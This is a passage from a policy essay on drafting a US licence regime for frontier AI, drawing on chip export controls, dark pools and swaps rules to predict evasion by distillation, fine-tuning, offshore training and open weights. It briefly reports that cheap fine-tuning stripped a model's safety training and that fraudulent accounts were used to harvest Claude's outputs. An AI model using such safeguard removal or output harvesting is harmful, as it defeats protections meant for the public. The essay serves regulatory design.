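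Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400. It later made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, so the processing score alone could trigger the licence requirement. It also added a measure of performance density (the score divided by the chip's area), because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. A lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

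Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's, and a density of about 2.9. The 2023 rule didn't measure memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can produce text, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was weak for training them.

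The government closed that gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or data-exchange speed, needed a licence. But that August it began allowing H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing score is more than six times the H20's. A rule in January 2026 opened case-by-case review for chips with both a processing score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second.

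The controls still had some effect. Chinese buyers got chips with slower connections, and later chips with far less processing power, so they had to buy more of them or write software to work around the limits, and the extra expense slowed them down. But each version of the rule left one useful quality of the chips unmeasured, and Nvidia's engineers had a strong incentive to find it.

### A way to predict the move

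The drafter should start with what people want from the regulated activity, then list every other way to get it, including products that nobody sells yet. Of the routes that the law doesn't cover, people will generally take the one with the best mix of price, effort and quality, until the licensed route offers a better mix.

Suppose a fund saves €100 on an order by using a dark pool instead of an exchange. A batch auction would save it €80 and a dealer €50. If the law closes the dark pools, the fund moves to the auction and saves €20 less, and the exchange gains nothing. If the law closes the auctions too, the fund goes to the dealer. The exchange gets the order only when all of these routes are closed or no longer save money. Canada's rule worked by making the dark route less profitable rather than closing it.

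Different customers will rank the routes differently, which is presumably why the European volume scattered. Their rankings can also change once customers start to move, because some routes work well only when many customers use them.

Where an AI licence has a training-compute threshold, a developer can get some of the capability people want from a model without doing much training of its own.

### Distillation

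In January 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually clean test of distillation. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47 per cent, so distillation closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that model and R1.

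That evidence covers one subject and one pair of models, and a distilled model tends to fall short of its teacher. Still, developers evidently think distillation is worthwhile. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, computing used to generate synthetic training data counts towards a model's total, but this hardly changes the student's total. If each of the 800,000 examples ran to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), R1 would have needed roughly 3 × 10^20 operations to write them, about three millionths of a 10^26 threshold. Training R1 took far more computing, and the student's total leaves that out.

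Distillation requires the student model to have access to a teacher model, so a law could require licensed developers to watch for bulk collection of their models' answers and report it. This wouldn't help when the teacher is an open-weight model like R1.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. Muennighoff and colleagues showed in early 2025 that it can take little data and computing. They fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions written by a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The original model solved 8 of the same 30 competition problems, and the fine-tuned model, s1, solved 15.

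At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for rented chips, those 26 minutes took about 10^19 operations. Training the original model took roughly 3.5 × 10^24, or 350,000 times as many. The scores are unremarkable now that much stronger models exist, but the ratio still shows that a threshold counting only the latest developer's compute would miss almost all of the compute behind the model.

Although s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview at mathematics, it remained well behind on a test of graduate-level science. A thousand examples can apparently teach a model to use what it knows more carefully, but can't teach it much that it doesn't know.

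Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff would be 10^25. If the original's computing is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification.

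The one-third test spares thousands of small businesses that adapt a model for their own use, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the line at the time. But s1 would have fallen short of the line by a factor of more than 100,000, and almost any attempt to strip out safeguards would fall short too. The test is a reasonable way to decide who must write the paperwork for a substantially new model, but a bad way to find dangerous modifications.

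A licensing law could instead count the original model's computing toward every descendant, so that a fine-tuned version of a frontier model would always count as a frontier model. This would cover every modified version but overwhelm the authority with applications. A better compromise might be to let a modified model rely on the original's licence unless the modifier weakens its safeguards or trains it for a listed dangerous field. The authority would then have to judge purposes and effects, which is harder than checking how much computing was used, but computing is the wrong measure for modified models.

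### More computation at the time of use

s1 solved two more of the 30 problems when Muennighoff and colleagues simply made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a set of visual puzzles. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent, roughly halving its errors.

In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold, without losing performance, by using ten to a hundred times more compute per answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26 and uses 30 times more compute per answer to match the larger model's performance. If training costs $100 million per 10^26 operations, the developer saves $270 million. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, each answer now costs 29 cents more, which cancels the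 saving after about 930 million answers.

This is a very expensive way to run a popular chatbot without a licence, but it adds only $290,000 for someone who needs a million answers to hard questions. Serious misuse, such as designing a weapon, probably needs few answers, so this route may be cheap for the people lawmakers worry about most, even if it looks expensive for the market as a whole.

A training threshold doesn't count the computing used to run a model, even though the developer may eventually use more for that than it used for training. Lowering the threshold would help only until developers shifted more computing from training to run time. A more direct approach would be to test models with as much run-time computing as a determined user could afford, and to make cloud companies report very large users, whether those users are training models or running them.

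Developers can also combine the three routes. The s1 model was built using another model's answers, a small amount of extra training and longer thinking, so a drafter who checked each route separately could conclude that none of them achieved much.

| Route | What the developer still needs | What a training-compute threshold counts | What the law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | The student's training, and perhaps the cost of writing the answers | Reports of bulk collection from licensed models |
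| Fine-tuning | An existing model it can modify | Usually a tiny addition | A trigger for weakened safeguards or training in dangerous fields |
| More run-time computing | A reasonably capable model and money for each answer | Nothing | Tests at high run-time budgets, and cloud reports that cover use |

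## Cover foreign developers, affiliates and open-weight models

A developer can also avoid a licence by putting the work in a company or country that the law doesn't cover, or by publishing a model's weights for other people to run. US banks used a method similar to the first after the financial crisis, when new rules depended on whether an American parent guaranteed its foreign affiliates' trades.

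### The missing guarantee

A swap is a privately negotiated derivative in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. Congress barred the regulation of such derivatives in 2000, then reversed that decision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave much of the regulatory work to the CFTC.

It was unclear how far the new rules would apply to American banks' activities abroad. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) describes a 17-word insertion that the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, and his staff wrote for the bill. It kept foreign activities outside the rules unless they had "a direct and significant connection with activities in, or effect on" US commerce. This satisfied a congressman who wanted to keep the banks' overseas business out of the law. A year later, one of Gensler's legal aides declared that the same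 words gave the CFTC authority over American banks worldwide.

The CFTC's 2013 guidance relied heavily on guarantees. If a US bank had promised to cover its London affiliate's obligations, the affiliate had to follow many of the US rules. Nearly all swap contracts carried such a guarantee at the time, so the test seemed likely to cover nearly all of them. The banks then asked their customers to sign contracts without guarantees. By one lawyer's estimate, the five largest banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014.

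Suppose the London affiliate loses $300 million on a swap and can't pay. If its parent in New York guaranteed the swap, the other party can claim the money from the parent. Without a guarantee, the other party has no claim on the parent, but the loss still appears in the parent's consolidated accounts, and the parent may well rescue the affiliate to protect its reputation.

SIFMA argued that dropping guarantees reduced the risk to the US financial system. There is something in this, since a parent with no legal duty to pay can walk away. But investors told Levinson that the change hardly affected what they paid. Either they expected a rescue anyway or they had little bargaining power. (According to one hedge fund's lawyer, JP Morgan told the fund to sign or find another bank.)

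The banks also had commercial reasons. European trading venues were turning them away to stay out of the CFTC's jurisdiction, and foreign customers threatened to leave. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, answered the criticism by pointing out that foreign regulators supervised these trades under rules that differed little on the main risks.

### How the regulators answered

In November 2013 the CFTC tried another test, based on where people worked. Treasury & Risk (2013) reported that traders based in the US had to follow the rules if they arranged, negotiated or executed a deal, even on behalf of an overseas affiliate. Foreign dealers objected and warned that they might move the work out of the US, and CFTC staff soon suspended the policy.

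In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring some affiliates whose accounts were consolidated with a US parent's to set aside collateral for swaps that didn't go through a clearing house, with or without a guarantee. *Double standards*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, explained that these affiliates would still escape the other rules. The CFTC adopted its cross-border collateral rule in 2016.

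Berkovitz (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, objected that a new cross-border rule in 2020 narrowed the definition of a guarantee. The 2013 guidance had also counted other formal arrangements that supported an affiliate as guarantees, because it prioritized substance over form. Under the 2020 rule, a guarantee exists only if the other party to the swap has a legal claim on the guarantor.

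The rule also dropped the staff test and the provisions on "conduits", foreign affiliates that trade with a customer and then pass the risk home through a second, internal swap. It added a category for large foreign subsidiaries, but the CFTC expected "few, if any" to qualify. Berkovitz noted that because the rule measures each subsidiary separately, a bank could set up another one when the first neared the limit. Dark pool operators can do the same with the 5 per cent threshold.

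Berkovitz was in the minority. The majority wanted one definition of a guarantee across the CFTC's rules, thought that banking supervisors already covered most of the large subsidiaries, and believed the CFTC should respect other countries' regulators. But Berkovitz cited data showing that several US banks booked more than 10 per cent of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries, and in some cases close to 50 per cent.

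The guarantee was a poor test because banks could remove it by changing a few words in a contract and still keep the business and the profits. Consolidated accounts are harder to change, since a parent company usually wants its investors to see what its subsidiaries earn.

### Euro swaps move to European desks

*Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2016) measured how trading responded to another Dodd-Frank rule, which required US firms to trade the most standard swaps on electronic platforms where customers could compare several dealers' prices. The platforms opened in October 2013 and became compulsory for those swaps in February 2014.

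The study used records from a London clearing house for January 2013 to September 2014, which showed who had traded and where they were based. After the platforms opened, trades between US and non-US parties fell from about 20 to 5 per cent of euro swap volume. Trading between dealers accounted for the whole fall. Among dealers with desks in the US and elsewhere, the US desks' share of this trading dropped from 25 to 5 per cent. Dealers that already did nearly all their business in Europe hardly changed, so the big banks seem to have moved trades between their own offices.

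Trading in dollar swaps didn't move. The rule applied if either party was American, and so many Americans trade dollar swaps that dealers would have struggled to avoid dealing with them.

Customers didn't move either. The platforms made dealers compete for customers' business, and trading costs for the dollar swaps fell by 12 to 19 per cent relative to similar euro swaps, saving customers $3 million to $6 million a day. Benos and colleagues think the dealers left because the platforms had to admit newcomers, whom dealers could still shut out in Europe. They say their evidence is consistent with this motive but is "not direct proof".

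These results suggest that developers will be most likely to comply with an AI licence where American customers are hard to replace and benefit from the licence themselves. For example, a hospital that trusts licensed models more has little reason to help a developer get around the licence.

### Who is within reach

An AI developer has at least four ways to move its work outside a law that covers only American companies training models in the United States. In each case, a US authority can usually still fine or inspect someone.

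| Route | Who is within reach | Duty that could fall on them |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign subsidiary trains the model | The US parent | Hold a licence for any model that a company in its group trains or uses |
| A developer rents chips abroad | The developer, if it or its parent is American; otherwise the supplier of American chips | Get a licence wherever the chips are; check who will use them |
| A foreign company sells access over the internet | US cloud hosts, resellers and businesses that build on the model | Offer only models that the authority has cleared |
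| A developer publishes the weights | The developer before release, if it is within reach; afterwards, businesses and cloud hosts that run the model | Pass tests before release; run only cleared models and declare changes |

Congress would have to state in the statute that it applies abroad, because US courts generally presume that a law applies only at home unless it clearly says otherwise. An agency that instead interprets an older power too broadly risks a lawsuit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department has since lifted the restriction.

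For affiliates, a law could say something like this (the wording is again an illustration):

> (1) A company within US jurisdiction is responsible for any frontier model that it, or a company whose accounts it consolidates, trains or uses in any country. (2) It is also responsible for a frontier model that another company trains, if the first company supplies most of the computing power and receives the model or most of the profit from it.

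The second paragraph covers arrangements that stop just short of ownership. Suppose an American developer owns 45 per cent of a foreign company, supplies its chips and has the exclusive right to use its model. The two companies might not consolidate their accounts, but the American developer has arranged the training and gets the resulting model. A cloud company that only rents out computing at market prices would not be responsible for its customer's model.

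A fixed ownership test is simpler. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended some of its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its restricted list. But International Trade Insights (2025) reported that the government suspended this rule for a year from November 10, six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China. If the affiliate rule were in a statute, the government would find it harder to suspend as part of a trade deal.

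The law could also require a foreign company to hold a licence if people in the US directed its training. This would cover a developer that moved only its chips abroad. But the CFTC's experience suggests that it might also lead the developer to move its researchers, who would be harder to bring back than the chips.

### Training has already moved abroad

Chinese developers have trained models abroad to get around US controls on chip exports. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre. If each server held eight chips, as is common, they had about 2,400 chips. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, those chips would take about four months to perform 10^25 operations.

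The engineers did not appear to have broken any law. Malaysia's trade ministry offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods, but said Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (Fortune, 2025).

Larger companies have done the same. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asian data centres. OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* cited two people with direct knowledge who said that offshore training rose steadily after the US restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. It stressed that such rentals were neither secret nor illegal at the time.

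These companies moved because they couldn't buy the chips at home, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many American developers would leave to avoid a licence. But it does show that leaving can be cheap, because a developer can rent existing chips abroad instead of building a data centre there, and can send its data by plane.

Congress has been slower than the companies. A bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House but is not law. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), so a cloud company that wanted to keep a customer could choose not to report it.

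The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The test is where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule still applies if someone resells the chips or the data centre takes on new customers.

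The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. That many chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations and ten years to reach 10^26. Even if a B200 counted for no more than an H100, Tencent's deal would be about 20 times the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, but a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected centres. That would be awkward for one huge training run but fine for several smaller ones.

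The rule's exemptions may matter more than its threshold. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. A company like ByteDance both runs recommendation systems and trains language models, and an outsider can't easily tell which of the two a chip is being used for.

Another exemption could undermine a future licensing law. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if they file monthly reports. The exemption makes sense for keeping chips away from China, but if Congress later required a licence only for training inside the US, an American developer could train in Malaysia without a licence under either the rule or the new law. The authority could at least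 see from the monthly reports where the chips had gone.

Data centres that already serve the affected customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Carnegie Endowment reported that many Chinese customers had signed five- to seven-year contracts, and International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described a rush for capacity in the days before the rule. An AI licensing law should therefore say from the start that it covers existing contracts, or developers will sign long ones while Congress debates it.

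Enforcement abroad still depends on the host country's cooperation. Singapore's police joined US agents in checking the premises of Megaspeed, a company US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A government that valued the business over good relations with Washington might refuse to help.

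### The case for and against exempting published weights

A published model may soon have thousands of unidentified users, whereas a subsidiary has a parent and a data centre has an owner. The drafter therefore has to decide what the law requires before publication and what it requires afterwards.

The EU AI Act partly exempts developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A free model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would therefore normally qualify, while one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would normally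 have the same duties as a closed model.

The American export controls of January 2025 went further. They covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published model. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models covered. The government never enforced these controls, and the November 2026 rule formally removed them.

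Openness lets start-ups and researchers work on powerful models without a large developer's permission, and lets outsiders look for flaws, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness*. They cite a study in which Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers and keep its patients' data private. But criminals used another open model to build WormGPT, which writes malware and convincing phishing emails.

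Nobel and colleagues also object to licensing schemes that open models could never satisfy. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to monitor their models after release, which they can't do once other people hold copies. Such a rule effectively bans open models, even if the legislature didn't intend a ban.

The argument against a full exemption is that published weights could become the main outlet for models that would otherwise need a licence. If the authority refused a developer permission to sell access to a model, the developer could publish the weights instead, and a hosting company it partly owns could start selling access the next day. This resembles the banks' treatment of guarantees, since the developer would give up formal responsibility but keep part of the profit.

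Publishing a model's weights to avoid the review would be expensive for most leading developers. A developer that earns $2 billion a year from selling access loses about $490 million during a 90-day review, but publishing the weights would let every competitor sell the same model and could put most of the $2 billion at risk. The exemption would appeal more to developers with little revenue to protect, including those trying to catch up and foreign companies that want their models widely used.

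How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. A year later it found a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The two figures measure different things, so they don't prove the gap has grown.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, a 90-day review would use up a closed developer's whole lead, and an exempt open-weight model could match the new model at launch. If they trail by seven months, the closed developer would still be about four months ahead. In either case, a dangerous ability the authority found in a closed model would probably appear in an open-weight one within the year. A licence that exempted open-weight models would mainly give people time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model could exploit.

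### Conditions for publishing weights

The following clause would ask an open developer only for things it can do before release:

> A developer must not publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations until the authority has cleared them. The authority must test the model after trying to remove its safeguards and after training it further in dangerous fields. It must decide within 60 days and may refuse only if publication would add substantially to what people can already do with published models.

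The tests have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, because doing so can cost less than a dollar. Nobody can recall the weights after release, so the model shouldn't be cleared automatically if the authority misses its deadline, even though a dark pool's form takes effect that way. While it waited, the developer could apply for a licence to offer the model from its own computers.

The last condition protects American developers from pointless refusals. If anyone can already download an equally capable model from a foreign company, blocking the American one would make its developer lose business and make nobody safer. But under this condition, ten releases that each add a little could together add a great deal without any being refused. The authority could deal with this by comparing each new model with those published at least a year earlier, but American developers would then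 fall behind foreign ones that faced no such limit.

The clause might also face a constitutional challenge. US courts have treated computer code as speech, and they are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2000 case in which a federal court nevertheless barred publication of a program that broke DVD encryption. It is unclear how a court would treat model weights, so Congress should carefully record its evidence of danger.

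The law could also treat the parts of a model separately. Nobel and colleagues argue that a model can be partly open, because a developer can release its code, training data or weights independently. If the authority refused to let a developer release a model's weights, the developer could still publish its code and test results, and give selected researchers supervised access to the model.

### A registry of cleared models

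None of this binds a foreign developer with no business in the US. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would put the duties on the American companies that supply or use its models. (The article proposes an industry body under a government supervisor, and most of it concerns how to run that body.)

The law would forbid cloud hosts, resellers and businesses from providing access to a closed foreign model unless the industry body had certified the version offered in the US. Foreign developers would have to meet the body's rules without voting on them, much as foreign companies that list shares on US exchanges follow rules they didn't write.

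The government supervisor would keep a registry of open-weight models and test them at public expense. Businesses could deploy only models on the registry. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a second test. Each business would also have to declare, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

Testing each model once avoids duplicated work. If 500 businesses each spent $200,000 testing the same model, they would spend $100 million to learn what the supervisor could learn for $200,000. A public list is also easy to check. A cloud company could compare it with the models it hosts, and a hospital could ask a supplier which listed model it was using.

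The declaration would be harder to rely on. Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken safeguards by accident. An honest business could therefore sign a false declaration. It would be safer to give businesses a standard test to run after fine-tuning and have them declare the result.

Thomas concedes that no scheme can fully solve the problem of foreign models. Blocking won't stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model, and regulation will cover businesses better than individuals. Thomas still thinks the scheme is worthwhile, because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

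The registry would probably be enough for ordinary failures, such as a bank relying on a model that leaks its customers' data, because it would keep dangerous models out of American businesses. It is less likely to prevent the catastrophes that are the main reason to license frontier AI, since somebody who wants help making a weapon can download an unregistered model and run it on a few rented or privately owned chips. Only the developer, or its own government, could keep the weights off the internet.

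### Recognising other countries' approvals

In the long run, Google's proposal, which Thomas endorses, would have each country test its own developers' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would help with the foreign developers that a US authority can't inspect. It would also give developers less reason to move, because they would gain little by leaving one strict country for another.

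Swaps regulators allow substituted compliance, under which a dealer can follow a foreign country's rules if the CFTC finds them comparable. Berkovitz voted for every comparability finding that came up under the 2013 standard, which required the foreign rules to be as comprehensive as the American ones. The 2020 rule lets the CFTC approve a country if "some or all" of its standards are comparable, and consider any factors it finds appropriate. Berkovitz expected this to make requests very hard to refuse.

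Waiting for other countries to adopt similar rules can also take years. The EU adopted platform rules for swaps in January 2018, almost four years after the American requirement began. Benos and colleagues thought the EU rules could remove the imbalance that had split the euro market.

An AI agreement would need a stricter standard than the 2020 rule, because one careless approval could release a dangerous model everywhere. The countries could agree on a minimum set of tests, share the results and keep the right to repeat the tests. Results from tests that involve biological weapons or secret cyber methods would be difficult to share, so the first agreements would probably be between close allies. That would leave out China, whose developers publish some of the strongest open models.

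Recognition also shouldn't pass automatically from one country to the next. Suppose the US accepts British approvals and Britain accepts those of a third country with much weaker tests. If the US had to accept every model that was lawful in Britain, a developer could reach American customers with only the third country's approval. The US should accept only models that Britain itself has tested, and should be able to suspend recognition quickly if British standards fall.

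## Decide who may grant exemptions

No legislature can foresee every exception that a licensing law will need, so the law must also specify who can add more. Congress could keep that power and write each exemption into the statute. It could let the licensing authority make exemptions by public rule, after publishing a draft and inviting comments. Or it could let officials decide case by case. Securities regulation has used all three methods. The federal government's dealings with AI developers in 2026 are an example of the case-by-case method without a licensing statute.

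### Exemption by letter

Before 1996 the SEC could exempt an exchange from registration only if its trading volume was small. Registration didn't suit the new electronic systems. The 1934 Act was written for exchanges that brokers owned and ran together, and it gave those brokers a say in choosing directors, so a company that owned its trading system and ran it for profit couldn't easily comply.

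SEC staff got around the problem with "no-action letters", in which they tell a company that they won't recommend enforcement action if it does what it has described. The SEC's *Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements for Trading Systems Operated by Brokers and Dealers* (1994) lists letters, starting in 1985, to the sponsors of 22 trading systems, nine of which were still running at the time. In return, sponsors had to report their trading volume, customers and any applicants they had turned away, and to warn staff before making material changes.

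One of these letters went to RMJ, a broker whose system let investors trade options on US government debt anonymously. Two Chicago futures exchanges that competed with the system asked a federal appeals court to overturn the letter. The court refused, Easterbrook (1989) explained in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, because staff had taken no position on whether the system was legally an exchange, and courts generally can't review a decision not to prosecute. Judges don't see which other cases the agency would have to drop to pursue a new one.

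The exchanges did better with a second complaint. The SEC had also registered Delta, the clearing house that guaranteed the system's trades, and the court held that the SEC could do so only if the system wasn't an unregistered exchange. Although versions of the plan had been before the SEC for five years, Easterbrook found that it had never explained, in this case or any other, whether it considered such systems exchanges. The court gave the SEC 120 days to decide. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Says RMJ's Options System Is No Exchange*, the SEC decided that this system was not an exchange.

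One argument for deciding by letter is that the regulator can watch a new kind of system in operation before classifying it. A second judge, Thomas Fairchild, thought the SEC could arguably do this. A regulator that wrote a general rule in 1985 would have been guessing about electronic trading.

But the letters lasted much longer than an experiment needed to. By 1994 the SEC itself called them an "imperfect vehicle", since it learned only about the systems that had asked for one, and newcomers were left unsure what they would have to do. In 1997, while these systems were growing rapidly, the SEC's *Regulation of Exchanges* conceded that deciding case by case had made the whole market harder to supervise, for example by putting the systems under the oversight of exchanges and dealer associations that competed with them for orders.

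### The 1996 power and the rule that used it

In 1996 Congress gave the SEC a much broader power. Under the U.S. Code's *General exemptive authority*, the SEC can exempt any person, security or transaction from almost any part of the 1934 Act, with or without conditions. It must find that the exemption is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest" and consistent with protecting investors. Congress excluded a few subjects from this power, including the rules for government-securities dealers and, since 2010, many of the rules for derivatives.

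The SEC used its power to grant exemptions when it wrote Regulation ATS. It asked for ideas in May 1997, published a draft in April 1998, received seventy comment letters and adopted the final rules in December 1998, about 19 months after it began. Afterwards, operators of new trading systems could read the conditions in the rules, and the same conditions applied to every system in the same position.

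The 1996 power also covers individual exemptions, which the SEC grants by order. An order is better than a staff letter because the commissioners have to make the public-interest finding themselves, and a person harmed by a final order can ask a court to review it. The SEC also publishes the results in *Exchange Act Exemptive Notices and Orders*, and in 2026 it invited comments on one application before deciding. It can still refuse to consider an application "in its sole discretion".

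Exemptions written into a statute are the hardest to change. Congress passed an energy-trading exemption in 2000 and narrowed it only in 2008, after both Enron and Amaranth had collapsed. A statute is therefore a good place for limits that nobody should be able to waive, but not for technical exceptions that may soon be out of date.

### Informal approval of AI models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The Miami Herald described reports that the White House was studying an order that would let it block unsafe models. OpenAI reportedly favoured the idea, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had reservations.

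President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, was milder. It set out a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom developers and the government would choose together. The order also stated that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorised a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

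Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

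OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The administration's voluntary framework was reportedly finished in early August, but The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to publish it.

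The government had serious reasons to act quickly. According to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If they were right, a 19-month rulemaking would have been too slow to help, and publishing the method would have helped attackers. Releasing a model to partners first can also give defenders a head start. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might get access. Even the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

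These reasons justify acting quickly and keeping technical weaknesses secret, but they don't explain why nobody outside the government could learn the standard for approval. Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan had argued for regulating developers instead of models, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration itself did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Ball, who later joined OpenAI, also complained that the export controls came with about 90 minutes' notice, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

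### Trusted partners as an unwritten exemption

Access for trusted partners worked much like an exemption, though legally it can't be one because there is no licence to be exempt from. Between June 26 and July 8, a security company on OpenAI's list could use GPT-5.6 while a competitor off the list could not, and there were no published criteria for joining the list.

A 12-day delay does little harm. But Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long "early" access can last. A developer and the government could therefore restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

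The SEC's staff letters were more orderly than what officials did in 2026, because they set out conditions and relaxed a duty that Congress had imposed. The restriction that officials relaxed in 2026 had not come from Congress. The excluded competitor would probably fare no better in court than the Chicago exchanges did over RMJ's letter, since OpenAI had agreed to the government's request and there was no formal order to challenge.

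The White House has since added more voluntary commitments. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. These deadlines apply only to the six companies, so another equally capable developer would not have to meet them unless it also agreed.

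### Rules for making exceptions

A licensing statute could combine the three methods like this (the wording and numbers are illustrations):

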